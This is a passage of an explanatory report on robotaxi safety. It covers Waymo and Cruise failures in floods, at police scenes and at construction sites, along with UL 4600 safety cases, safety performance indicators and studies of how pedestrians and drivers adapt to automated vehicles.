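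The hand-signal recall followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo followed an officer's directions until something briefly obstructed the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped, so the car had probably stopped as directed, then moved when it lost sight of the officer. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a similar fault in an earlier recall, in which cars stopped for a school bus and then moved again while its red lights were still flashing.

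A human driver told to wait by an officer keeps waiting when a passing truck hides the officer from view. Software can do this only if it stores the instruction and keeps it in force until the officer cancels it. It then also needs a rule for when the instruction expires, because an officer may leave once the lights are working again, and a car still waiting for the officer's signal will block the intersection. Waymo finished updating its fleet on November 6, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

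The failure was a gap in the car's capability, not in its ODD, even though no public ODD or permit seems to name hand signals. Traffic law requires drivers to obey an officer, and a company that offers rides on city streets at all hours has taken on that duty. The car also recognised the officer and interpreted the first instruction correctly.

Better tracking of the officer will not solve every case. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer, or if the police send it towards a highway where it may not drive. The second situation could actually arise that month, because California had just barred Waymo from freeways and the company had stopped using them nationwide. A car sent towards a freeway can disobey the officer, leave its permitted domain, or stop and block the diversion.

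### Emergency scenes

Emergency scenes are harder still, because the police may not have had time to direct traffic. On February 17, 2026, a Waymo carrying a passenger drove past several marked police vehicles into a standoff in Atlanta and stopped in the middle of it, according to *Waymo Robotaxi Stalls in Police Standoff After Recall of 2,000 Vehicles*. An officer had to disengage the automated system by hand before roadside staff could take the car away. It was the second such incident in a few months.

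In August 2025, a grass fire broke out beside Interstate 280 near Redwood City, California, and highway patrol officers told drivers to reverse along the freeway, which a Waymo could not do. The Machine Herald (2026), a machine-written news site that cites TechCrunch, reports that a remote assistant called 911 and that an officer then spent about 30 minutes moving the car to a parking lot. Reversing on a freeway is normally illegal and very dangerous, so engineers have good reason to prevent it. This is one of the clearest ODD gaps in the public record. The remote assistant could not get the car to reverse, because an assistant who can only advise the car cannot make it perform a manoeuvre it lacks.

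A third case involved a rolling roadblock, in which patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes of a freeway to hold traffic back. In the autumn of 2026 a Waymo in California tried to overtake one and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. Hogan had never heard of the practice before moving to the state, but slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car the first time, assuming that other drivers should keep back from a police car swerving with its lights on. A driver can work this out from a general idea of what the police are for, but software that has learned specific situations may have learned nothing that applies, and may treat the patrol car as a slow vehicle to get around.

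An operator can geofence a standoff that began five minutes ago only if someone tells it in time. Otherwise, it depends on the car recognising the scene or the police knowing how to move the car. Waymo has invested in both. After the blackout, it said it had trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its vehicles and would update the training. This helps, but it also gives work to people already busy with the emergency, such as the officer on Interstate 280 who spent half an hour on one car during a fire.

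### Fallen wires and wet concrete

Cruise had two much-publicised failures in San Francisco in 2023. In March, after a violent storm, two of its empty cars drove through caution tape and into fallen overhead wires that had powered the city's buses. Cruise sent staff to retrieve them. In August, another car drove into a street under construction, although there were reportedly cones and workers with flags at the ends of the block. It got stuck in freshly poured concrete, which the city had to have laid again.

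The terms the California DMV announced in 2021 for Cruise's first deployment permit covered streets, hours, speeds, light rain and light fog. They did not mention wires or wet concrete, and it would have been strange to list them. Both hazards are hard to see because a wire is thin and may hang at any height, and wet concrete is flat and grey like the road around it.

In both cases, people had already found the hazard and marked it off with tape or cones, which are common on city streets. A car that reliably stayed out of marked-off areas would have avoided the wires and the concrete without knowing what either was, along with many hazards that nobody has thought to list. No ODD list can cover every hazard of this kind, but rare hazards are often marked by common objects, and a developer can test how well the software responds to those objects. This partly addresses the heavy tail described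 by Koopman. It doesn't help when a hazard is so new that nobody has marked it, as on the flooded road in San Antonio.

### The operators' reply

Waymo says that these cases are rare and that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. When it recalled its software over flooding, it pointed out that it was providing more than half a million trips a week. It also presents recalls as routine. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the company's statement to Gizmodo that its two November recalls were "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach".

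The reply is good as far as injuries go. Both cars that flooded in San Antonio were empty, as were the Cruise cars caught in the wires and the concrete, and the blackout mainly caused delay. If Waymo's crash figures are right, a city that banned robotaxis because of these cases might well end up with more people hurt.

But an average over all driving is a poor measure of performance in rare conditions. Suppose that one mile in 100,000 is on a flooding road, and that a robotaxi is 100 times as likely to crash there as elsewhere. Its overall crash rate rises by only about 0.1%. The operator can fairly say that floods add little to the total harm, but that total would be almost the same whether its cars handled floods well or badly. Measuring how well they handle floods requires counting the floods they met and recording what they did in each. In San Antonio, where Waymo had only a few dozen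 cars even in September, two cars were flooded in 16 days.

At half a million trips a week, even a condition that arises once in a million trips turns up every two weeks. Crash statistics leave out most of what went wrong in the blackout because they don't count a taxi that blocks an intersection for an hour. It was partly luck that the flooded cars were empty. Waymo acknowledges in the recall report that entering such floodwater can lead to loss of control.

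### Sorting the cases

Most of these failures were capability gaps, at least in part. The operators had usually foreseen the condition in some form, and the software had some response to it, but the response was too weak or ended too soon. Listing more conditions in the ODD would not have helped much in those cases. The table gives the most plausible reading of each failure, though the companies have published too little about their internal limits for outsiders to be certain.

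| Case | Type of failure | Reason | Known change |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Antonio flood, April 2026 | Capability gap | The car detected the water but only slowed down | Limits by weather and place, then better flood detection |
| San Francisco flood, November 2026 | Capability gap, and possibly supporting services | A car blocked a passable lane, and a rider could not reach support | Service suspended for the day |
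| San Francisco blackout, December 2025 | Supporting services | Cars could cross dark intersections but waited for remote assistants | Outage information for the cars, so that they ask less often |
| Cruise cars in North Beach, August 2023 | Supporting services | The mobile network was overloaded, according to Cruise | None known |
| Officer's hand signals, recalled November 2026 | Capability gap | The car followed the officer until something obstructed the officer | Software update |
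| Atlanta standoff, February 2026 | Probably a capability gap | The car drove past marked police vehicles | None known |
| Freeway grass fire, August 2025 | ODD gap | Officers asked for a manoeuvre that the car could not perform | None known |
| Rolling roadblock, autumn 2026 | ODD gap or capability gap | Freeways were in the domain, but this police practice may not have been considered | Freeway driving suspended |
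| Cruise cars in fallen wires and wet concrete, 2023 | Both | Nobody had listed the hazards, but tape or cones marked them off | None known |

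## How the safety standard UL 4600 handles gaps in the domain

Longer ODDs would not have prevented most of the failures in American cities. A developer therefore needs a way to find out, after launch, which conditions the ODD left out and which the vehicle handles worse than expected. UL 4600, a safety standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, makes finding these conditions part of the case that a vehicle is safe.

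Underwriters Laboratories, an American standards organization, published the first edition of UL 4600 in April 2020. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* traces the project to a talk in April 2018 by Mike Wagner, head of the safety company Edge Case Research. A month earlier, a self-driving Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Philip Koopman, then the company's chief technology officer and a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became the lead technical contributor. Koopman, who also made the heavy-tail argument, has written much of the published commentary on the standard. A panel of 31 experts from carmakers, technology companies, an insurer, universities, a consumer group and the US Department of Transportation approved the text. The current edition, the third, was published in March 2023. It added autonomous trucks,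 according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

### A standard for the argument

"We're standardizing the safety case," Koopman told Mobility Engineering Technology about UL 4600, which contains no driving test and no maximum crash rate. *Automated Vehicle Safety Update for 2021* (Koopman, 2021) illustrates a safety case with the claim that a vehicle avoids pedestrians. The argument is that the vehicle detects pedestrians and steers around them, or stops if it can't. Detecting, steering and stopping each become a smaller claim that needs its own tests, analysis or simulations. A full safety case is a large tree of such claims, and the top one is that the vehicle is acceptably safe.

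The developer also decides what "acceptably safe" means, because UL 4600 sets no acceptable level of risk. Carmakers who follow ISO 26262, the main standard for malfunctions in vehicle electronics, tend to judge one hazard at a time. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that a UL 4600 safety case concerns the overall risk, and that prompt 6.1.1.3.a highly recommends summing the individual risks. Summing matters most if many rare hazards together make up a large share of the risk.

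Most of the standard's 291 pages consist of numbered clauses, each with a list of prompts, or topics for the developer to consider. The prompts range from lightning striking a moving vehicle to black tyre treads on a freshly paved black road. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) lists the prompts' grades as mandatory, required, highly recommended and recommended, plus "pitfall" for mistakes to avoid. The lower the grade, the more freedom the developer has to leave a topic out.

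The lists let a new team learn from what earlier teams overlooked. They are long, but Koopman says that developers need to address only the topics that matter for their vehicle. The maker of a shuttle that never leaves an airport could presumably dismiss many of the prompts about city traffic in a few lines. The lists are also incomplete, like any list of driving conditions. In the scope section of the current edition, UL (2023) calls the requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" and expects design teams to add topics.

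### Excluding a condition

The scope section also covers places that an ODD does not mention. A developer may not assume lane markings or orderly traffic by default. If the vehicle needs them, the safety case must explicitly exclude places without them. UL's examples of such places include a farm field used as a car park, with cows and hay bales in it, and a street where a crowd has gathered around a burning building. A developer who does not exclude the field, even by oversight, is in effect claiming that the vehicle can park there. In this respect, an ODD under UL 4600 works as a list of exclusions, even if its author wrote it as a list of permitted conditions.

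A developer that excludes a condition from the ODD must argue that the exclusion does not itself cause unacceptable risk. UL gives the example of an ODD that excludes snow. Snow can still start falling during a trip, so the developer argues that the vehicle can end the trip by stopping in its lane, even in snow. The developer must also give evidence that snow is rare enough locally for the risk of these stops to be acceptable. Waymo's California ODD similarly excludes widespread snow or ice. Under UL 4600, the company would have to show how often its cars might meet these conditions during a trip and what they would do.

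In another of UL's examples, the ODD excludes unpaved roads without lane markings, and the developer argues that the map and geofence will keep the vehicle off them. But resurfacing can also leave a paved road without markings for a few days while traffic still uses it, so the developer has to explain how the operator will quickly find out about such roads.

Under UL 4600, the developer works through the standard's prompts, justifies what the ODD leaves out, and keeps checking the result on the road. The standard cannot sensibly demand proof that an ODD is complete, since nobody could supply it. For evidence about things that are difficult to reproduce, prompt 5.4.3.2 requires safety performance indicators (SPIs), which are measurements with thresholds that show whether a claim still holds. Data from the road can therefore overturn the claim that the ODD is complete enough.

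### Leaving the domain

Traditional safety cases often rely on a person to stay within the stated conditions, such as a pilot who avoids extreme weather. Koopman and Widen argue that this is inadequate for an autonomous system, which normally has to enforce the ODD itself. It may have to refuse a trip that would leave the domain. It also needs an acceptably safe response when an unforeseen event forces it out at short notice.

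*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) sets out an argument of this kind for automated trucks that drive between freight hubs. It treats departures from the ODD as inevitable on open roads. The top claim is that a truck leaving its ODD does not cause unreasonable risk, and three smaller claims support it:

1. The truck correctly classifies the conditions listed in its ODD.
2. It compares them with what the ODD permits and recognises when it has left.
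3. Recognising this makes the truck carry out a manoeuvre that reduces the risk, such as a controlled stop.

The argument is useful for listed conditions but weak for gaps in the ODD. Like the car on the foggy motorway, a truck whose ODD has no entry for standing water would still classify itself as inside its domain as it drove into a flood. Unless something else stops the truck, the developer has to learn about the gap from what happens on the road.

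### Safety performance indicators and the feedback loop

Chapter 16 of UL 4600 covers metrics and safety performance indicators (SPIs). It originally defined SPIs as performance metrics related to safety. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) explains that this was broad enough for developers to apply the label to things like ride quality. Ratiu and colleagues quote a stricter definition from the standard, in which an SPI compares a metric with a threshold and is tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the developer must treat the claim as false.

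Collisions and injuries are lagging indicators, which record harm after it happens. Leading indicators, such as the time a vehicle spends too close to the car in front or how often one sensor fails to detect a pedestrian, are meant to give earlier warning. A note in the standard, 16.2.2.6.2, rules out relying on lagging indicators alone. Leading indicators can also reveal a weakness that a backup hides. A car that acts on the majority result from three sensors may drive perfectly well while the same sensor is outvoted every few minutes, but its safety case probably relies on the assumption that such errors are rare.

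Ratiu and colleagues set out the argument for using SPIs as a loop. Engineers first attach SPIs to the claims in the safety case, though in practice they can cover only some of the claims. The vehicles then collect data and report any breach, as clause 16.3.1 requires. Under note 9.1.4.6.3, the developer must also link the data to the component version it came from, since a breach may concern only one software release.

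Engineers look for the root cause and revise their estimate of the risk. The operator can immediately lower speeds, keep vehicles off certain streets or, in an extreme case, ground the fleet. A lasting fix may need new software or training data, after which engineers update the safety case and often the safety performance indicators. Clause 16.3.2 covers these improvements. The time available for a fix depends on the added risk and the size of the fleet, because a large fleet will meet the same problem again sooner.

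The loop also restarts when the developer changes the software. Clause 14.6.2 requires developers to reduce the risks of updates, and prompt 14.6.2.2 requires them to consider whether the SPIs need updating too. UL 4600's scope section also includes changes in the environment, the types of object on the road and how people and vehicles behave, because these can happen without an update. For instance, a developer might learn from an SPI for detection errors that electric scooters have arrived in a town.

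Another group of SPIs counts surprises, such as objects that the software classifies with low confidence or keeps switching between two classes. If surprises become more frequent, the software may have got worse or the streets may have changed. Someone still has to examine the individual cases to tell whether the software has a bug that needs fixing or the car has met an unlisted condition that requires a change to the ODD. Counting surprises is probably an operator's best chance of noticing an ODD gap before it causes harm, but it misses errors that the software makes with high confidence, such as classifying a flooded street as merely wet.

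### An invented SPI for standing water

Suppose the robotaxi operator in the river town has added an exclusion to its ODD for standing water more than 10 cm deep. It closes streets it knows are flooded, but taxis sometimes reach deep water before anyone has reported it. The operator attaches an SPI to its claim about what the taxis do when that happens.

| Part of the SPI | Invented entry |
|---|---|
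| Claim | A taxi that meets water more than 10 cm deep stops before entering it at least 99 times in 100 |
| Measurement | The number of entries in each batch of 50 encounters with water that deep |
| Threshold | Two entries in a batch |
| Immediate response | Taxis keep off all low-lying streets in rain |
| Argument reopened | The claim that taxis recognise deep water, the tests behind it, and the injury estimate that depends on it |

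A water sensor mounted 10 cm above the road records each time a taxi enters deep water. The sensor has to be separate from the cameras, because if the cameras missed the water, they would also fail to record the entry. Staff use video and depth measurements to identify when a taxi stopped in front of deep water. Entries and stops add up to the number of encounters. The entry rate is calculated per encounter because a rate per mile would hide poor performance in a flood.

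The two-entry threshold is a compromise between false alarms and missed problems. If the claim is true and taxis enter the water exactly 1% of the time, about 9% of batches of 50 will still contain two or more entries and raise a false alarm. A threshold of one entry would raise a false alarm in about 40% of batches. The two-entry threshold will detect the problem in about 97% of batches if the true rate is 10%, but in only about 72% if it is 5%. These figures assume that the encounters are independent, but one storm may supply half a batch, all on the same two streets, so the SPI will be less reliable than they suggest.

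When a second taxi enters deep water, the operator closes low-lying streets to its taxis in rain that same day, before it knows the cause. Suppose engineers then find that the software mistakes muddy water at night for wet asphalt. The original tests used clear water in daylight, so they no longer support the claim, and the engineers must check any other claim that relied on them. They also revise the injury estimate. With 200 encounters a year and an injury in one entry out of 20, a 1% entry rate means one injury every ten years. A 4% rate, as in the batch that caused the breach, means one every two and a half years. The closures last until the taxis pass new tests at night and in muddy water.

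An even earlier indicator would be how often a taxi detects possible deep water and drives on slowly, as the car swept away in San Antonio had done. This could be measured without any taxi entering the water.

The operator has this SPI only because it already knows about floods. Before the first flood, its safety case made no claim about standing water, so there was nothing to attach an SPI to. Ratiu and colleagues propose "meta-SPIs" to find such gaps. One of these records any loss that no lower-level SPI had warned of, which shows that the set of SPIs was inadequate. In the river town, it would record the first flooded taxi, which could help the operator protect later ones. Ratiu and colleagues also accept that an SPI can stay within its threshold while its claim is false, and that a leading indicator may not give enough time to respond. They present an initial argument for their proposal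 and do not report a trial on a fleet.

### Unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

Koopman and Widen explain that ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without a malfunction, deals with two kinds of insufficiency. Incomplete requirements broadly correspond to an ODD gap, and technical limitations of the system broadly correspond to a capability gap.

Engineers who use ISO 21448 sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They try to shrink the group of unknown, hazardous scenarios until no unreasonable risk remains. For example, a test car might come across a flooded underpass that nobody had considered. The scenario is now known but still hazardous. If engineers then program the car to stop in front of the water, and tests confirm that it does, the scenario is no longer hazardous.

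Developers cannot count the scenarios that remain unknown, so they have to infer from the rate of new discoveries when to stop searching. This is difficult if the distribution of scenarios has a heavy tail. Koopman and Widen note that ISO 21448 presumes a developer can make the specifications complete enough before deployment. UL 4600 depends less on this presumption because developers continue to test the safety case in service, using safety performance indicators (SPIs). However, this means some discoveries happen with members of the public in the car or on the street.

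*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) assigns malfunctions to ISO 26262, functions that work as designed but are inadequate to ISO 21448, and the overall safety case to UL 4600. A developer can therefore use the search for unknown scenarios under ISO 21448 as evidence in a UL 4600 safety case.

### A concept of operations

An ODD describes where and under what conditions a vehicle drives, but a robotaxi's safety also depends on how the company runs the service. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, proposed in May that developers write a concept of operations to accompany the ODD. This document would describe what the service offers, how trips begin, what remote assistants do, how staff handle particular situations and how the company expects the service to grow. Industries such as defence and oil and gas already use these documents.

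The main benefit of a concept of operations would be to show when a safety case needs to be reviewed. In the San Francisco blackout, the ODD had not changed, but the fleet had grown too large for the remote confirmation checks from Waymo's early deployment. A concept of operations might have stated the number of cars per assistant and the number of calls expected at once. Exceeding either figure would then have prompted a review, just as a new city or road type does. Fraunhofer IESE's *ODD Change Management* describes a related aim of linking the ODD's entries to the safety documents that depend on them, so that engineers could see which work they must repeat after a change.

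A safety case under UL 4600 includes the infrastructure, services and support processes that affect safety, and must identify where safety depends on people. But the standard leaves out the details of how to make sure those people do their jobs well, as well as the safety of remote driving by humans. A concept of operations would at least record what the staff are supposed to do. Exponent, which sells help with these documents, gives no example of one that caught a problem. It also says that many companies already have the information scattered across other documents, so they would mostly need to reorganize it.

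### Voluntary use and private safety cases

UL 4600 is voluntary, and companies that follow it can keep the results private. The developer chooses the safety performance indicators (SPIs) and their thresholds, so a developer worried about breaching a threshold can set a looser one or measure something else. The assessor must be independent of the development team but may work for the same company. Koopman told Mobility Engineering Technology that when the assessor signs off, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room."

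Koopman's unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that the standard doesn't prescribe particular technology, so that it remains useful as designs change. An outsider who obtained an assessment report would learn how far a developer has met the requirements without seeing trade secrets. The second edition, from 2022, strengthened the independent assessment, which must now examine the technical substance of the safety case as well as its form.

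According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), the voting draft of UL 4600 requires a developer who claims acceptable perception to report at least how often the system misses real objects and how often it detects objects that aren't there. Required measurements are harder to manipulate than ones the developer chooses, although the developer still sets the threshold for acceptable perception.

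These replies answer the complaint about flexibility better than the complaint about secrecy. An honest developer can use UL 4600 to find weaknesses in its own reasoning, but a passenger or a city official cannot tell whether it has done so. Koopman himself seems to have had doubts about the voluntary approach. In his talk *How safe is safe enough for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), he asked whether conformance to safety standards should remain optional.

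Companies have mostly used the standard as guidance. Fratrik and Nneji (2020) listed early supporters that included Aurora, Baidu, Intel, Nissan and Uber's self-driving unit, along with the insurers Liberty Mutual, AXA XL and Munich Re. Waymo was less enthusiastic that year, calling it a "suggested standard" in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). Waymo and the truck developer Aurora have since cited it in published accounts of how they build safety cases, according to UL Standards & Engagement. Citing the standard is a much weaker commitment than conforming to it, and publishing a method does not disclose the thresholds or results.

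The committee that approved the first edition of UL 4600 included members from the US Department of Transportation and state government, but its approval did not make the voluntary standard law. California now requires applicants to submit a safety case. A regulator that receives one could ask for the safety performance indicators (SPIs), their thresholds and a record of every breach. This would remove much of the secrecy without requiring the company to publish its designs.

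## How people on the road change their behaviour around automated vehicles

A safety case depends partly on assumptions about other people, such as how often pedestrians step into the road and how much room drivers leave when they change lanes. Developers get these figures from tests, when people have not yet learned how the vehicle behaves. After launch, the same people encounter it every day. If the taxis in the river town always stop, some residents will no longer wait for a gap in the traffic. Software that coped with one pedestrian stepping out per hundred miles in testing may then have to cope with five over the same distance.

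People can learn to exploit cautious robotaxis only once the taxis are on the road, so the vehicles themselves cause this kind of drift. Electric scooters, by contrast, would have reached the town without any robotaxis. The ODD already listed pedestrians, but the evidence can go out of date as their behaviour changes, even if the streets and the software stay the same.

### The crossing game

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) makes the best-known prediction of this kind. It uses the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. At a crossing without a signal, the pedestrian and the car each do better by going first, but both do badly if neither gives way. The table shows invented payoffs for this game in seconds, with the pedestrian's first and the car's second. A collision counts as a loss of a million seconds.

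| | Car gives way | Car drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian steps out** | 0, −5 | −1,000,000, −1,000,000 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | −10, −5 | −10, 0 |

When a pedestrian wants to cross in front of a car, two outcomes are stable, meaning that neither side would gain by changing its choice alone. Either the pedestrian waits and the car drives on, or the pedestrian steps out and the car gives way. On most streets the pedestrian waits, even with the right of way, because the driver may be drunk or distracted. Suppose being hit is as bad for the pedestrian as losing 1,000,000 seconds, and waiting takes 10 seconds. If one human driver in 1,000 fails to stop for a person in the road, stepping out carries an average loss of 1,000 seconds, so the pedestrian does better to wait. If a robotaxi fails to stop only once in a million times, the average loss is one second, so the pedestrian does better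 to step out. With these numbers, the better choice switches at one failure in 100,000.

Millard-Ball writes in UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* that riding in a self-driving car would be like driving down a street "filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children".

The prediction assumes that pedestrians can tell which cars drive themselves, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* also reports. If one car in ten has a human driver and all the cars look alike, a pedestrian who steps out loses about 100 seconds on average and should wait instead. The share of human drivers would have to fall below about 1% before stepping out became the better choice. Today's robotaxis are easy to recognise by their roof sensors, so people can learn to treat them differently while most traffic is still human-driven.

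Millard-Ball notes in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) that the car must also have room to stop. A car at 30 mph needs roughly 20 metres to stop on a dry road, so it may hit someone who steps out closer than that, however cautious its software is. The game of chicken also leaves out courtesy, fines and the human driver in the next lane who may not stop.

Finally, the pedestrian has to believe that the car will almost never fail. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally* (2023) models a pedestrian who estimates a car's fixed strategy from earlier encounters. Someone can learn from a few dozen encounters that the car usually stops, but nobody crosses the road often enough to confirm a failure rate of one in 100,000. People who rely on such a rate must get it from news reports, videos or the company's own safety claims. Those claims may therefore affect behaviour as much as the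 car's driving does.

The belief may also be wrong. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) summarises a test by the Washington Post journalist Geoffrey Fowler, who repeatedly tried to cross at a marked crosswalk in San Francisco. In one week he recorded more than a dozen Waymos that didn't stop for him.

### Drivers and pedestrians on real streets

The most detailed street evidence on drivers concerns cut-ins, in which a vehicle changes lanes into the space ahead of another. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) identifies 706 cut-ins in front of a Waymo and 3,172 in front of nearby human drivers, drawn from 25,906 short recordings made by Waymo's cars. The median gap between the bumpers was 7.58 metres ahead of a Waymo and 9.57 metres ahead of a human driver. The difference is small, about a fifth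 of a standard deviation, but most of it remained among vehicles moving at similar speeds (7.51 against 9.25 metres).

Drivers seem slightly more willing to cut in close ahead of a Waymo, but not extremely close. Gaps under 10 metres made up 68.0% of cut-ins ahead of a Waymo and 51.8% of other cut-ins, while gaps under 5 metres were less common ahead of a Waymo, at 9.1% against 14.4%. In 91.4% of the Waymo cases, the vehicle cutting in was going at least as fast as the Waymo, so the gap was not closing at that moment.

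The study cannot show that drivers learned to do this, because it compares two kinds of target vehicle rather than earlier and later months. Waymo published the dataset in 2021, long before most of its present service existed. Waymo's cars also leave more room ahead, and a driver might move into that room without noticing what kind of car it is. Alhuraish and colleagues recommend an extra buffer of at least 2 metres in the planning software, but if spare room is part of the cause, a larger buffer could attract still more cut-ins.

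Pedestrians may behave as usual when they first encounter a driverless car. Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) hid a driver inside a car-seat costume and recorded 67 people encountering the car at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. Pedestrians reported seeing no driver but still managed the encounter. A company testing before launch would mostly record first encounters like these.

In *Pedestrians’ perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions*, Hulse (2022) studied how people behaved around four driverless shuttle pods in Greenwich, London, in 2018. The pods ran at about 9 mph on a path shared with walkers, joggers and cyclists. Of 66 pedestrians who reached a crossing point as a pod approached, 89% did not wait, compared with 60–65% in earlier studies of human-driven vehicles. Nearly half of the 66 crossed in front of the pod. But along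 the path, 95% of people who met a pod head-on moved aside for it, as did 73% of those it approached from behind. Cyclists, joggers and walkers did not differ significantly in how often they yielded.

Hulse concludes that Millard-Ball's prediction was not borne out, partly because 267 local people surveyed before the trial thought pedestrians would be no safer around automated vehicles. The crossing figures alone could be read as supporting the prediction, but they are weak evidence either way, because many people will walk in front of something moving at 9 mph whoever is driving, and there were no human-driven pods for comparison. The observations covered only five weeks, and Hulse accepts that people might become bolder with experience.

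### Simulators and a slow test vehicle

Experiments can expose the same person to automated vehicles repeatedly, which the street studies did not do. In *Over time and under pressure* (2026), 30 pedestrians crossed in front of automated cars and lorries in two virtual reality sessions. In the second session, they started crossing 31% earlier and looked at the vehicle 59% less. Their skin conductance responses, a sign of arousal, fell by 56%. Yang's *Automated Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) also found that people in a pedestrian simulator changed their crossing decisions over repeated encounters.

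These changes are large, but participants also get used to the simulator. Someone who has found that a virtual lorry can't hurt them has good reason to relax in the second session. Researchers would need a matching group facing human-driven vehicles to separate growing trust in automation from growing comfort with the headset.

Drivers may also copy automated vehicles without exploiting them. Automated trucks or cars can drive very close together in a platoon because their controls react faster than people. In *Driving next to automated vehicle platoons*, Gouy, Wiedemann and colleagues (2014) asked 30 people to follow a car on a simulated motorway. The platoons beside them kept gaps of 0.3 seconds (about 9 metres at 110 km/h) in one condition and 1.4 seconds in another. People followed the car ahead more closely when they were beside the tighter platoons, and spent more time less than one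 second behind it, although their own reactions were no faster.

The effect did not carry over from one platoon condition to the next, so drivers seem to have been imitating nearby traffic rather than forming a lasting habit. Robotaxis tend to leave long gaps, so drivers who imitate them would presumably become more cautious.

In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) used a real vehicle, though it moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second. At each step, its software chose either a fast or a slow speed. It became more likely to yield as the pedestrian got closer, but it was never certain to. Twenty-seven people made 20 crossings each, walking in tiny steps to match the vehicle's pace. When a pedestrian and the vehicle were on course to meet, the pedestrian won 57% of the time.

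The pedestrians' behaviour best fitted a model in which they treated a collision as no worse than a 3-second delay. That would be absurd on a road, but it is understandable when the vehicle is crawling and has a safety operator on board. The operator made three emergency stops, all because participants, who had read that someone would protect them, were deliberately testing whether the stop worked. Participants said afterwards that they would have been less aggressive without the emergency stop, which is a small demonstration of the crossing game. Soni and Fox analyse the 20 crossings together, so their results do not show whether people became bolder with practice.

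### Deliberate interference

Some people want to stop the vehicle rather than get past it. In two of the 264 passing encounters Hulse studied, a pedestrian forced a pod to stop or crawl. One man deliberately stayed in front of the pod, and another pressed his face against its window, apparently delighted.

In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco found that placing a traffic cone on the bonnet of a Cruise or Waymo car would immobilise it until someone removed the cone. The trick needed no technical knowledge and did no damage. The activists posted videos so that others could do the same, and it spread much faster than people could have learned it by trial and error. Developers can't just program the cars to ignore cones, because the cars need to respond to cones that mark hazards, such as the wet concrete that a Cruise car drove into.

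Other attacks have been destructive. In February 2024, a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed the windows of an empty Waymo and set it on fire. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, people burned several more, and Waymo stopped service near the protests. A human driver who sees a hostile crowd can turn round early or edge out of it, but a robotaxi designed to avoid harming anyone nearby may be unable to leave once people surround it.

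Withdrawing the cars narrows the domain, which is probably the right decision because a stranded taxi endangers its passenger and a crowd could set it on fire. But it also means a few hundred people can deprive everyone else in a district of the service. Operators could not have predicted the timing from any amount of test driving, but they can plan in advance who decides to withdraw the cars and how quickly they leave.

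Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* rejects fines based on the cars' own cameras as politically impossible, and separate lanes for robotaxis as too slow to introduce in existing cities. It prefers social disapproval, perhaps with a loudspeaker on the car. It offers no data, but disapproval seems more likely to work on a man strolling across against the lights than on someone protesting against the cars.

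### More assertive driving

An operator can also change what people learn by making its cars yield less readily. WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* reports that the engineering professor William Riggs saw a Waymo creep forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing. Waymo says it aims to make its cars assertive so that they blend in and are more predictable.

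There is a case for assertive driving between cars. *The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* (2026) models a driver who cuts in because the automated car is certain to brake, and treats such cut-ins as a main source of disruption in mixed traffic. Drivers have less reason to cut in if the car sometimes holds its place. But pedestrians at a marked crosswalk often have priority by law, and assertive driving there can mean failing to give way. In Fowler's dozen cases, the cars might have been driving assertively or misjudging whether he meant to cross, and a pedestrian at the kerb can't tell which.

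The crossing game also shows why nobody could restore the old deterrent in full. With the payoffs in the table, a car would have to drive on instead of stopping for about one in every 100,000 people in its path, so a fleet that met a million such people a week would hit ten of them. Soni and Fox suggest a milder penalty, the discomfort of a vehicle coming too close. Waymo's cars may cause this discomfort when they creep forward, whether or not the company intends it.

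Making automated vehicles more assertive creates a new risk. An operator can update thousands of cars in a few days, but a resident who has spent a year learning that they stop early will not know that anything has changed. The pedestrians most confident that the cars will stop would then be the most likely to misjudge them.

### Detecting lasting adaptation

None of these studies follows the same street from a robotaxi service's first month into its second year. Hulse describes a useful model, a study of a New Zealand street that planners turned into a space shared by cars and pedestrians. Vehicles had priority in 91% of encounters before the change. Pedestrians had priority in 52% of encounters in the first year afterwards and 53% in the second, so the new behaviour appeared early and lasted.

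A robotaxi operator could produce a similar record from its own sensors by plotting a few rates against months since launch:

| Measure | Rate | What else could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins with a gap under 10 metres | Per 1,000 miles, at similar traffic speeds | Heavier traffic, or software that leaves longer gaps |
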